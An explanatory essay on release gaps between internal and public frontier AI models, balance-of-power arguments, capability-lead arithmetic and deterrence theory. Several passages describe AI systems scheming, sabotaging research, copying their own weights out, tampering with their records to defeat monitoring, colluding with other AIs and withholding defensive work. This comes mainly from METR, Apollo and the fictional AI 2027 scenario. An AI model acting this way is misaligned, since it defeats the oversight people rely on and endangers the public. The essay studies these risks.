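# Unreleased frontier AI and the argument that many AI systems will keep each other in check

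## Safety through many AIs and the problem of unreleased models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, carry out scientific research and work as agents, taking long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As the models improve, many researchers worry that one AI system, or the people who control it, could become too powerful for anyone else to resist. Some optimists answer that there will be many such systems, controlled by many different people, so rivals will hold each other back and people who are attacked will have their own AI to defend them.

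That answer assumes that the various parties have AI of roughly similar strength, but the way companies release their models gives a reason to doubt it. A developer normally uses a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can. This creates a release gap between the internal frontier (the most capable models inside a developer, released or not) and the public frontier (the most capable models that anyone outside the developers can ordinarily use). Researchers can measure the gap in months or in capability, for instance as a difference in time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time). Sometimes the gap is a whole generation, or one major step in a developer's series of models, and regulators, security teams and the public are then working with the previous generation.

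### Two reasons for optimism

The balance-of-power argument holds that many AI systems of similar strength, controlled by different parties, will prevent any one from dominating. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes this as "polytheistic AI", in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. The result would be a multipolar world, where several actors hold comparable AI capability.

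In its strongest form, this argument relies on competition between companies, not on anyone's benevolence or on finding one institution trustworthy enough to hold the most powerful technology in the world. If one company's AI begins to seize money, computing power or political influence, other companies have tools about as good and strong motives to expose it. People also seem to deeply distrust any single holder of advanced AI. In nine small online polls, Buterin asked whether people would prefer one body to monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everyone. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. Competing AIs may not need to be equally strong. Buterin has since argued that even the world's second-strongest AI could build adequate defenses, though the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo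 (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thought a six-month lead was probably too big for that.

Buterin describes the argument but does not fully believe it. Ethereum's developers have worked for years to stop any one program from running more than half of their network, and their effort brought the dominant program's share down from above 70% to under 45%. Without such effort, Buterin notes, many ordinary markets end in monopoly. AI adds the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The strongest AI might pull ahead very quickly, and Buterin sees no force that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than humans.

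Buterin has more faith in defense. The same essay proposes "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that make attacks easier. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Where people can easily protect themselves, a community can keep its freedom without handing power to a strong protector. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among stronger neighbors. A society can try to get the same effect with technology. Buterin's candidates include air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of epidemics and faster vaccines against disease, and hardened operating systems and cryptography against hackers.

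AI-enabled defense is the use of AI to protect software, health, institutions and people against attacks that AI makes easier. Defenders start with some advantages. They own the systems under attack, so they can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, and a properly repaired flaw is no use to later attackers, however capable. Many of the defenses on Buterin's list hardly depend on having the best AI. For example, an air filter traps particles regardless of which model helped design the pathogen, although a more capable attacker might look for a route other than the air.

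In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) admired Buterin's essay but observed that markets often undersupply safety and security, and that Buterin does not specify what would correct this. According to ChainCatcher's summary (2025) of a follow-up essay, Buterin proposed supplementing defense with legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and with a worldwide "soft pause" in hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99%.

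### From training to release

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a usable version exists, the developer's staff begin to work with it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, especially AI research, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude writes a significant proportion of the company's code. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note that the internal version of a system may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers eventually get, and that outsiders know very little about these arrangements.

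The developer may then give early access to chosen outsiders, such as governments or cyber defenders. General release comes last, usually as a paid service that runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

Anthropic's Mythos class of models went through all of these stages except open weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) states that Mythos Preview, which had advanced abilities relevant to hacking, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Selected defenders of important software then got access through Project Glasswing. The general public first got access to a Mythos-class model in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards, as the commentator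 Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* (2026).

Safety testing is the least controversial reason for the wait. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney worry about unreleased models but still call the months of testing and refinement a good thing. A developer needs that time to find out what a model can do and to build the filters and monitors it will be released with.

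Fear of misuse could keep a model unreleased for much longer, perhaps permanently. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a debate in and around Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the same point in criticizing the companies in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. If a developer's monitors cannot catch a model helping a user make a bioweapon, Patel argues, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the training of the next model. This seems right, but it shows only that secrecy leaves much of the danger in place, not that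 release would be safe.

Computing power is scarce as well, and chips that are serving customers can't be used to train the next model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Patel and the industry analyst Dylan Patel discuss a shift of computing power from serving users to training as recursive self-improvement gets closer. Releasing a model also takes staff time. A public product needs an interface, arrangements with cloud partners, legal work and extra training in tasks such as slide design. A company needs none of these when it uses the model to do AI research.

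Companies also have a competitive reason to keep models internal, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals do not have it. Acharya and Delaney give the example of an internal-only coding assistant at Google, trained on the company's proprietary data. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead can use its AI to extend its lead, and they think companies may cut back on outside access for this reason.

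How the gap changes over time depends on which of these motives is behind it. A delay for testing ends when the tests do, but the competitive motive gets stronger as models get better at research. For this reason, Acharya and Delaney thought in 2025 that the gap could widen, and Patel now expects it to. Both forecasts are based on incentives, and at least one large incentive favors release, since sales to outside customers help pay for the chips.

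### The objection

*The Hidden AI Frontier* is an early statement of the concern. When Acharya and Delaney published it in August 2025, OpenAI had just released GPT-5 while keeping back, for what it said would be months, another model with gold-medal performance at the world's leading mathematics competition for school students. Their essay describes policymakers as "flying blind" about capabilities of this kind. What mainly troubled Acharya and Delaney was that a foreign state might steal or sabotage an internal model, or that the model might itself prove untrustworthy. The objection to the optimists starts from the same fact, that the best models are out of sight, and applies it to the balance of power:

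1. Defense works only if the defenders' AI is close in capability to the attacker's. Records of real attacks and repairs bear on this, and so does engineering knowledge about particular defenses, because some of them (the air filter, again) depend much less on AI than others.
2. The leading developer's best models are internal. Here the evidence consists of company documents, the dates on which staff first used a model, and testimony. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anonymous testimony of this sort is better at establishing that a gap exists than at measuring it.
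3. Others hold the previous generation. For the general public this is true whenever the release gap spans a generation. Rival developers are a different matter, since they have internal models of their own, and so are outsiders with early access. Testing the premise means comparing one company's internal models with another's and finding out who has been let in.
4. That difference decides contests. Experiments that pit stronger models against weaker ones speak to this directly, and historical cases of secret technical leads do so by analogy. There is also theoretical work on how a lead in time turns into a lead in capability.
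5. So counting released models overstates the balance. This is a conclusion and needs no evidence of its own. If the other four statements hold, a list of ten closely matched public models describes the public frontier and says little about who would win a serious conflict.

The argument depends most on the claim that a one-generation lead decides contests, which is easy to accept too quickly. Nielsen, writing in another context, notes that chess programs are vastly better than any human player, yet humans still run the game of chess. Being better at a task does not automatically give a system, or its owner, control over people who are worse at it. An attacker with a better model still needs money, equipment, access and often accomplices. But chess programs only play chess, a closed game, while the worry here is about systems that can hack computers, persuade people and improve AI itself.

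A release gap can also help defenders. If the attackers are criminals who can use only public models, security firms with early access can repair software before the public version arrives. Acharya and Delaney call this period an "adaptation buffer" and want companies and governments to use it. But the same months of delay hurt defenders if the attacker is someone inside the company or the model itself.

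Unreleased models also threaten the two optimistic arguments to different degrees. If three companies have equally strong unreleased models, power among them stays balanced whatever models the public has, and each could in principle detect and resist an attempt by another to dominate. But a hospital or a small country defending itself with last year's model doesn't benefit directly from that balance, and has to hope that one of the three companies will take its side.

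### Who might misuse a hidden lead

A company's leaders could turn its best model to their own ends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such misuse requires no release, so tests just before release come too late to prevent it. METR thinks society would not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Buterin fears more specifically that, just as OpenAI could serve more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, similar tools of management and surveillance might let a five-person board rule a country. Rival companies with comparable internal models could resist, as could the company's own staff or the state, but only if they knew what was happening. This is why Stix and colleagues stress the danger of power that accumulates undetected.

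A government might instead control the company, openly or through pressure behind the scenes. Stix and colleagues set this possibility aside but remark that many of the same concerns would remain. It plays a large part in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast. In Inference Magazine's summary of the story, the United States and China each nationalize their AI efforts, companies stop releasing their best models, and most countries, along with parts of the US government, have no idea how far AI has advanced until a whistleblower goes to the press. The scenario doesn't prove anything about what governments will do, but it illustrates a weakness in relying on the number of companies for safety. A government can take charge of several at once, and rivalry among them would then no longer limit its power. The remaining checks would be the balance between states and whatever courts, legislatures and elections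 could still do. Company heads and political leaders could also act together, which Kokotajlo compares to a junta.

Finally, the AI system itself could exploit the lead. METR describes how a model with goals its developers did not intend might sabotage further research, copy its own parameters to outside computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, possibly before training had finished. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about "scheming" systems, which pursue such goals covertly. A company that unknowingly uses one for AI research gives it access to computing power and lets it help design its successors. In this case the company is on the weaker side too, because its staff may have nothing better than the previous generation of models to check the new model's work.

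Rival models might help against a scheming system, but only if they do not share its fault, and developers who train in similar ways may well produce similar faults. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. With many developers at the frontier, each has to get this right.

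## Models of how a lead in time grows into a lead in capability

If outsiders always get each new model six months after its developer does, they stay equally far behind in capability when progress is steady and fall further behind every year when it is speeding up. This follows from simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to say how much a lead would matter in a conflict. Much of the 2025 debate over the scenario *AI 2027* was about that question.

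### Three patterns of growth

Buterin described three patterns in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. In the first, every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, so the ratios between them stay constant. A system that is twice as capable as another today will still be twice as capable next year.

In the second pattern, growth is faster than exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last. A developer that is slightly ahead also improves slightly faster, so the ratio of its capability to its competitors' grows. Recursive self-improvement could produce this pattern.

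Buterin considers a sudden jump the worst case. A developer might discover nanotechnology, a way to multiply its computing power by 100, or some improvement in algorithms. It could use the discovery immediately and find the other available improvements before anyone else. Buterin doubts that competitors would stay "within sight of each other" under such conditions. But a company in third place could also make the discovery and move into first. If it used the new model only internally, nobody outside would know that the order had changed.

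The exponential case is easy to calculate. If some measure of capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind, the leader has doubled L/D times since it was where the follower is now. The ratio between them is therefore 2^(L/D). METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time for time horizons was about seven months and its latest is about 3.6 months, which gives these ratios:

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
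|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Progress is about twice as fast in the right-hand column, so a follower has to halve its lag to keep the same ratio. The formula also shows how companies can be in a close race even when the release gap is wide. At the faster pace, the ratio is only 1.2 for a rival one month behind the leader, but 3.2 for members of the public who are six months behind.

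Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example of faster-than-exponential growth in national economies. In the example, a country's output is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Its growth rate is always k times its current output, so the larger economy grows faster.

A smaller economy follows the same curve later, so the formula also covers a lag in time. If the leader's curve will reach infinity in R months and the follower is L months behind, the leader's economy is 1 + L/R times the size of the follower's. With a constant lag of three months, the ratio is 1.25 when a year remains, 2 when three months remain and 4 when one month remains.

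The formula has to fail at some point, because nothing real grows to infinity. Davidson expects followers to catch up eventually once a leader reaches the limits of technology. But a leader could use a temporary advantage to gain a lasting one, for instance by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging its rivals.

These numbers don't measure relative power. If one model's time horizon is 1.8 times another's, its owner won't necessarily win 1.8 times as many conflicts. The advantage might be decisive if an attack depends on a task that only the stronger model can finish, but it might make almost no difference if both can. The weaker side may also be able to run more copies, try more often, or rely on police and soldiers. In its review of *AI 2027*, Inference Magazine also doubts that time horizon tracks practical usefulness very closely.

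The size of the ratio also depends on what one measures. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson estimated that at the pace of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead is a factor of about a million in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That implies a doubling roughly every nine days. Davidson then guessed that the same lead was like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and smarter by perhaps twice the gap between a median expert and a top one.

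### The secret model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In January 2027, OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2, can triple the pace of the company's research on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to concentrate on AI research. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

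Agent-3 follows in March. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as external release, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. In July competitors release models that approach the capability OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. At that point the best public model is a reduced version of a model OpenBrain built more than six months earlier. Allied governments are furious to find that OpenBrain and the US government have been showing them obsolete models.

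A few months' lead matters so much in AI 2027 because of the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that, with AI's help, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. In August, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind OpenBrain, but its multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. If both figures apply to the same baseline, each further month adds 15 months of ordinary progress to the gap. AI 2027 acknowledges that faster research reaches diminishing returns sooner, and that algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

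Inference Magazine's reviewer thinks the multipliers would be much smaller at first, between 1.2 and 3 times, compared with the speedup of about five times that the *AI 2027* forecast expects from superhuman programmers. The disagreement is about what holds research back. Results from small experiments often fail to carry over to large models, so a company may have to test an idea at ten or twelve scales. Each test can take days or weeks, and there is never enough computing power to run them all. Given two companies with 1,000 human researchers each, the reviewer would bet on one with 6 million advanced chips for experiments and 33,300 automated programmers over one with 5 million chips and 200,000 automated programmers.

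If this is right, a secret model helps its owner less than *AI 2027* supposes, at least until AI is much better than people at choosing which experiments to run. The leader's advantage would depend largely on how many chips it had, and large data centers are harder to hide than models. METR's shorter doubling time suggests that progress has sped up since the review, but the whole industry can speed up without the leader extending its lead.

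### The debate over a six-month lead

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economies and defenses stay roughly where they are. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and Buterin argues that defenders in such a world would have extraordinary technology too.

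Buterin's main example is biological attack, because in the story's darker ending an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which Buterin thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk that position on an attack that could partly fail.

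This argument works only if the second-strongest AI is on the defenders' side and not far behind. Buterin acknowledges this, calling defense unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He expects developers eventually to find all the serious bugs in critical software before they ship it, but only if AI that is very good at finding bugs is openly available. In the short term, an attacker with sole access to such an AI would find many of them. A release gap creates a period of sole access, and each new generation of AI can start another.

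Kokotajlo reposted the essay with comments, agreeing that a friendly rival AI could prepare and deploy defenses against any particular plan quickly enough. But Kokotajlo doubted that the defenders could overcome a six-month lead, because the stronger AI might think of a plan they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo also expected most rivals to disappear as the leader merged with them or drove them out of business with better products. Kokotajlo wrote that it would be more reassuring if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even when progress was fastest.

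How much a six-month lead matters depends heavily on how fast AI is progressing. At the doubling times in the table, a six-month lead is a factor of about two or three, and Kokotajlo's comments give no reason to think that a lead of that size would defeat a prepared defender. At the pace of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead is closer to Davidson's factor of a million, and a three-month lead is a factor of about a thousand. A limit of three or six months is therefore a judgment about one very fast scenario, and applying it to today's companies without adjusting for speed would be a mistake.

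Kokotajlo thinks that even in a close race, AIs would keep each other in check only if at least one company near the frontier had an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. He thinks this is unlikely, because the extra work of aligning an AI would probably set a company back by more than three months. That delay would leave the company too far behind to keep its competitors in check, unless they spent the time as well.

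Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", since both an AI takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure would take years. If attackers and defenders each have three years of building to do at a steady rate, and the defenders start six months late, the defenders will be five-sixths done when the attackers finish. If the building takes only six months, the defenders will only be starting when the attackers finish.

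Davidson and Buterin reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite assumptions. Buterin assumes construction is fast enough to get the filters into buildings before an attack, while Davidson assumes it is slow enough that six months is a short time. But slow construction gives little protection against attacks that need hardly any building, such as hacking and persuasion. Secrecy also weakens Davidson's argument, because defenders don't start preparing until they learn there is something to prepare for. The relevant delay therefore runs from the day the developer's staff start using a model to the day other people act on what they know about it.

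Davidson and Kokotajlo also debated physical build-out in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that if technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. Davidson agreed that this was a big advantage, much bigger than any the United States has had over China in the past 70 years. But Davidson expected software progress to level off eventually, so the countries behind would get AI about as good as the leader's while years of factory building still lay ahead. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader would control more than half of the world's useful production and could cut the others off.

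An appendix to Forethought's essay gives an example in which a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion and overtakes everyone else combined. Davidson's own estimate was that capital would double about once a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later judged the faster outcome more plausible than this, reasoning that the building would begin after a burst of software progress. A six-month or nine-month lead in AI would therefore not give a single company most of the world's industry unless factories and robots could reproduce themselves at an unprecedented rate.

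A close rival would also help those who have no frontier AI of their own. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines for chip factories. If the leading AI company offers ASML a bad deal, ASML can wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo was less impressed by this bargaining power, arguing that the leader would keep its best AI in-house, sell its second-best and refuse any sale that helped the buyer compete with it. A monopolist could seemingly do this, but Davidson pointed out that if two companies are nearly level, each has a reason to sell first.

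### Who makes the defenders' tools

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, objected that the defensive technologies in Buterin's picture would come from AI. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are all allied. If a vaccine or a sensor stood in the way of their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski thought that Buterin's argument needed a much more multipolar world, but that even hundreds of companies might not provide one if they all trained their models in similar ways. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought that several untrustworthy AIs might well cooperate.

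This objection depends mainly on whether some capable AI outside the alliance is trustworthy, and much less on speed than Kokotajlo's does. A defender who has to get tools from the attacker is in trouble whether the attacker is six weeks or six years ahead. The objection is weaker for defenses such as air filters, which people can make and test without advanced AI. It is stronger for new kinds of security software, because people may have no way to detect a subtle flaw that a superhuman programmer put there.

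Davidson suggested that a developer could catch an AI holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the developer would have some evidence that it was holding back and could train it not to do this again. Kokotajlo replied that the evidence would rarely be so clear, because experts disagree about which projects matter most. An AI could visibly work on many good projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Finnveden thought that pressure from the whole staff would still have a substantial effect, and Kokotajlo conceded that a company whose staff all distrusted their AI would be in a different situation. Outside experts could also help with such a check, but only if the company told them what its internal model could do.

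AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since explored a closer race. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the scenario with two American rivals, Elaris and NeuroMorph, that begin only one month behind OpenBrain. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text so that staff can monitor it, which makes its research less efficient. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and the two rivals merge as its lead grows. It grows for much the reason Kokotajlo gave, which is that being cautious takes time.

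The closer race gives the American government a second model good enough to examine the leader's, which it lacked in the original story. Elaris's model grows increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 is more intelligent and has already tampered with its own records, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied with China's leading AI. The story is fiction and can't show how likely such events are, but it identifies a benefit of near-equal rivals that the argument about filters and factories leaves out: a government can more easily shut down the leading AI when it has another advanced model to fall back on.

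In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The six authors, including Kokotajlo, also wanted to force AI companies to be more transparent and to slow research, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not arrive until 2040. Slower research would lengthen the doubling time D, so a given lag would produce a smaller gap in capability. Transparency would help outsiders find out how large their lag L is.

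## Theories of deterrence when capability is hidden

Two sides that disagree about the size of a lag in capability can end up in conflict even if the lag is small, and they may avoid conflict despite a large lag if everybody knows about it. Political scientists worked out why while studying how countries end up at war.

### How hidden strength can cause a war

War damages even the winner. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why countries don't avoid that damage by agreeing on terms that reflect their chances in a war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would do damage worth c(A) to A and c(B) to B. War is then worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B). Such deals exist however lopsided the contest is, because fighting always does some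 damage.

Settlements that both sides prefer to fighting can disappear if the two sides have different estimates of who would win. For example, a leader might have a powerful unreleased model while its rival has seen only the released version. The leader knows it would win with probability 0.8, but the rival thinks the chances are even. Fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the prize.

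| What the rival believes | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader wins with probability 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| The leader wins with probability 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the two sides together want more than there is to divide, so no split satisfies both. In the second row, any deal that gives the leader between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than war. The rival then gets only 0.1 to 0.3, after expecting about half. Knowing the leader's strength therefore keeps the peace by persuading the weaker side to give way, which is presumably less than optimists about a balance of power hope for.

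No deal is possible whenever the two estimates of p differ by more than the combined cost of fighting. Here they differ by 0.3, and the cost is 0.2. Low-cost conflicts are therefore the easiest to start by mistake. A nuclear war would be so destructive that even a serious misjudgment leaves room for a settlement, but a deniable cyberattack costs very little. Fearon has since written about AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Fearon doubts that it would let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed equal, because the defender can use decoys and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker can't rehearse a first strike under real conditions. If so, a nuclear power with a hidden lead is more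 likely to be tempted into hacking and sabotage than into an invasion.

The leader has at least two reasons not to tell its rival how strong it is. A weak country would make the same claim, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it, and proof can give the advantage away. Fearon illustrates both with the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused. Russia would not have believed a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

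An AI developer is in a similar position if its secret model is good at hacking. The most convincing evidence would be a list of the flaws the model has found, but the rival would then repair them. The developer could instead publish the solution to a problem that no released model can solve. That would be hard to fake, but it would show only the minimum that the model can do.

### When both sides can see the change coming

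Full knowledge doesn't always prevent war, because a country may attack when it sees that it will be weaker later. To illustrate Fearon's model of this with made-up numbers, suppose the prize yields a benefit every year, and each year's benefit is worth 90% as much as the one before, so this year's is a tenth of the total. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but both sides know the leader's next model will cut that to 20% from next year onward. War would still do each side damage equal to a tenth of what is at stake.

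Fighting now is worth 0.4 of the total to the rival. If the rival waits, the leader can offer it everything available this year, which is 0.1 of the total. After that, the rival can expect only a tenth of the remaining 0.9, so waiting is worth 0.19. The leader would promise more to avoid a war, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. So the rival attacks, even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

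Secrecy could prevent this kind of war, as long as the rival never suspected what was coming. Fearon mentions that the rising side could also prevent it by giving up some of the source of its new strength. For an AI developer, that could mean sharing access to the next model.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits Fearon's reasoning, since a monopolist with a competitor close behind is also about to lose relative power.

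### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears being left behind could threaten to disable the leading AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that no great power will let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the monopolist might dominate the others or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. A state that seeks such a monopoly should expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. If every state understands this, a bid for dominance looks much less attractive.

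MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other in retaliation, but it relies on acting first. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at about 100 times human speed. Rivals would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If that failed, they could openly attack data centers or power plants with cyberweapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

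MAIM works only if rivals can detect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy at present, and that for most companies a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They recommend information security strong enough to keep out well-financed terrorists, but not the most capable states. If a company shut out foreign spies completely, foreign governments would have to guess what it was building, which would undermine deterrence.

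The threat of sabotage also gives a developer a reason to look weaker than it is. For this reason, Jason Ross Arnold predicts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will use disinformation to understate their progress. Arnold's main concern is that a government could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and attack, or that it could miss a new model design and act too late. Spies can look for chips and data centers, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, on which it had spent much less than American developers spent on theirs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites DeepSeek and Sputnik,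 the Soviet satellite of 1957, as evidence that great powers don't reliably notice what their competitors are about to do.

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy research organization RAND, raised a related danger. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Arnold thinks the pressure could build on both sides at once, with each deciding to strike first because it fears the other is about to.

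Even with perfect spying, states would still have to decide what counts as going too far. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that automation of AI research increases gradually, so a developer can advance in small steps without obviously crossing a line. A model trained for programming will probably be good at AI research too, and even developers can't predict exactly how capable their next model will be. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to let states demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it would need those inspections to detect.

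MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments can monitor these activities more easily, though the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. This threshold is more practical for a halt but less helpful to anyone who wants frontier research to continue under mutual surveillance, because ordinary commercial AI needs the same chips.

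Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this doesn't help rivals detect anything under MAIM. They also say most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise thinks a rival would probably notice a takeoff of that length but could miss a sudden jump.

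Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a grid failure, while data centers running automated AI research may look from the outside like data centers serving customers. A vague threat can deter people from an obvious act, but it is less effective when they expect to go undetected.

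Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of circularity by arguing that states would start with what their spies can find out and use the pressure of sabotage to move toward formal verification. This could work if the spying is good enough at the beginning, but that depends on weak security at the developers, who are under pressure to fix it.

MAIM is a theory about governments. A company can't lawfully sabotage a competitor's internal model, and a hospital or a small country lacks the means. If the leaders of an American company misused a secret model within the United States, the closest thing to a MAIM response would come from the Chinese government.

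### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The strongest theoretical case against visibility concerns accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

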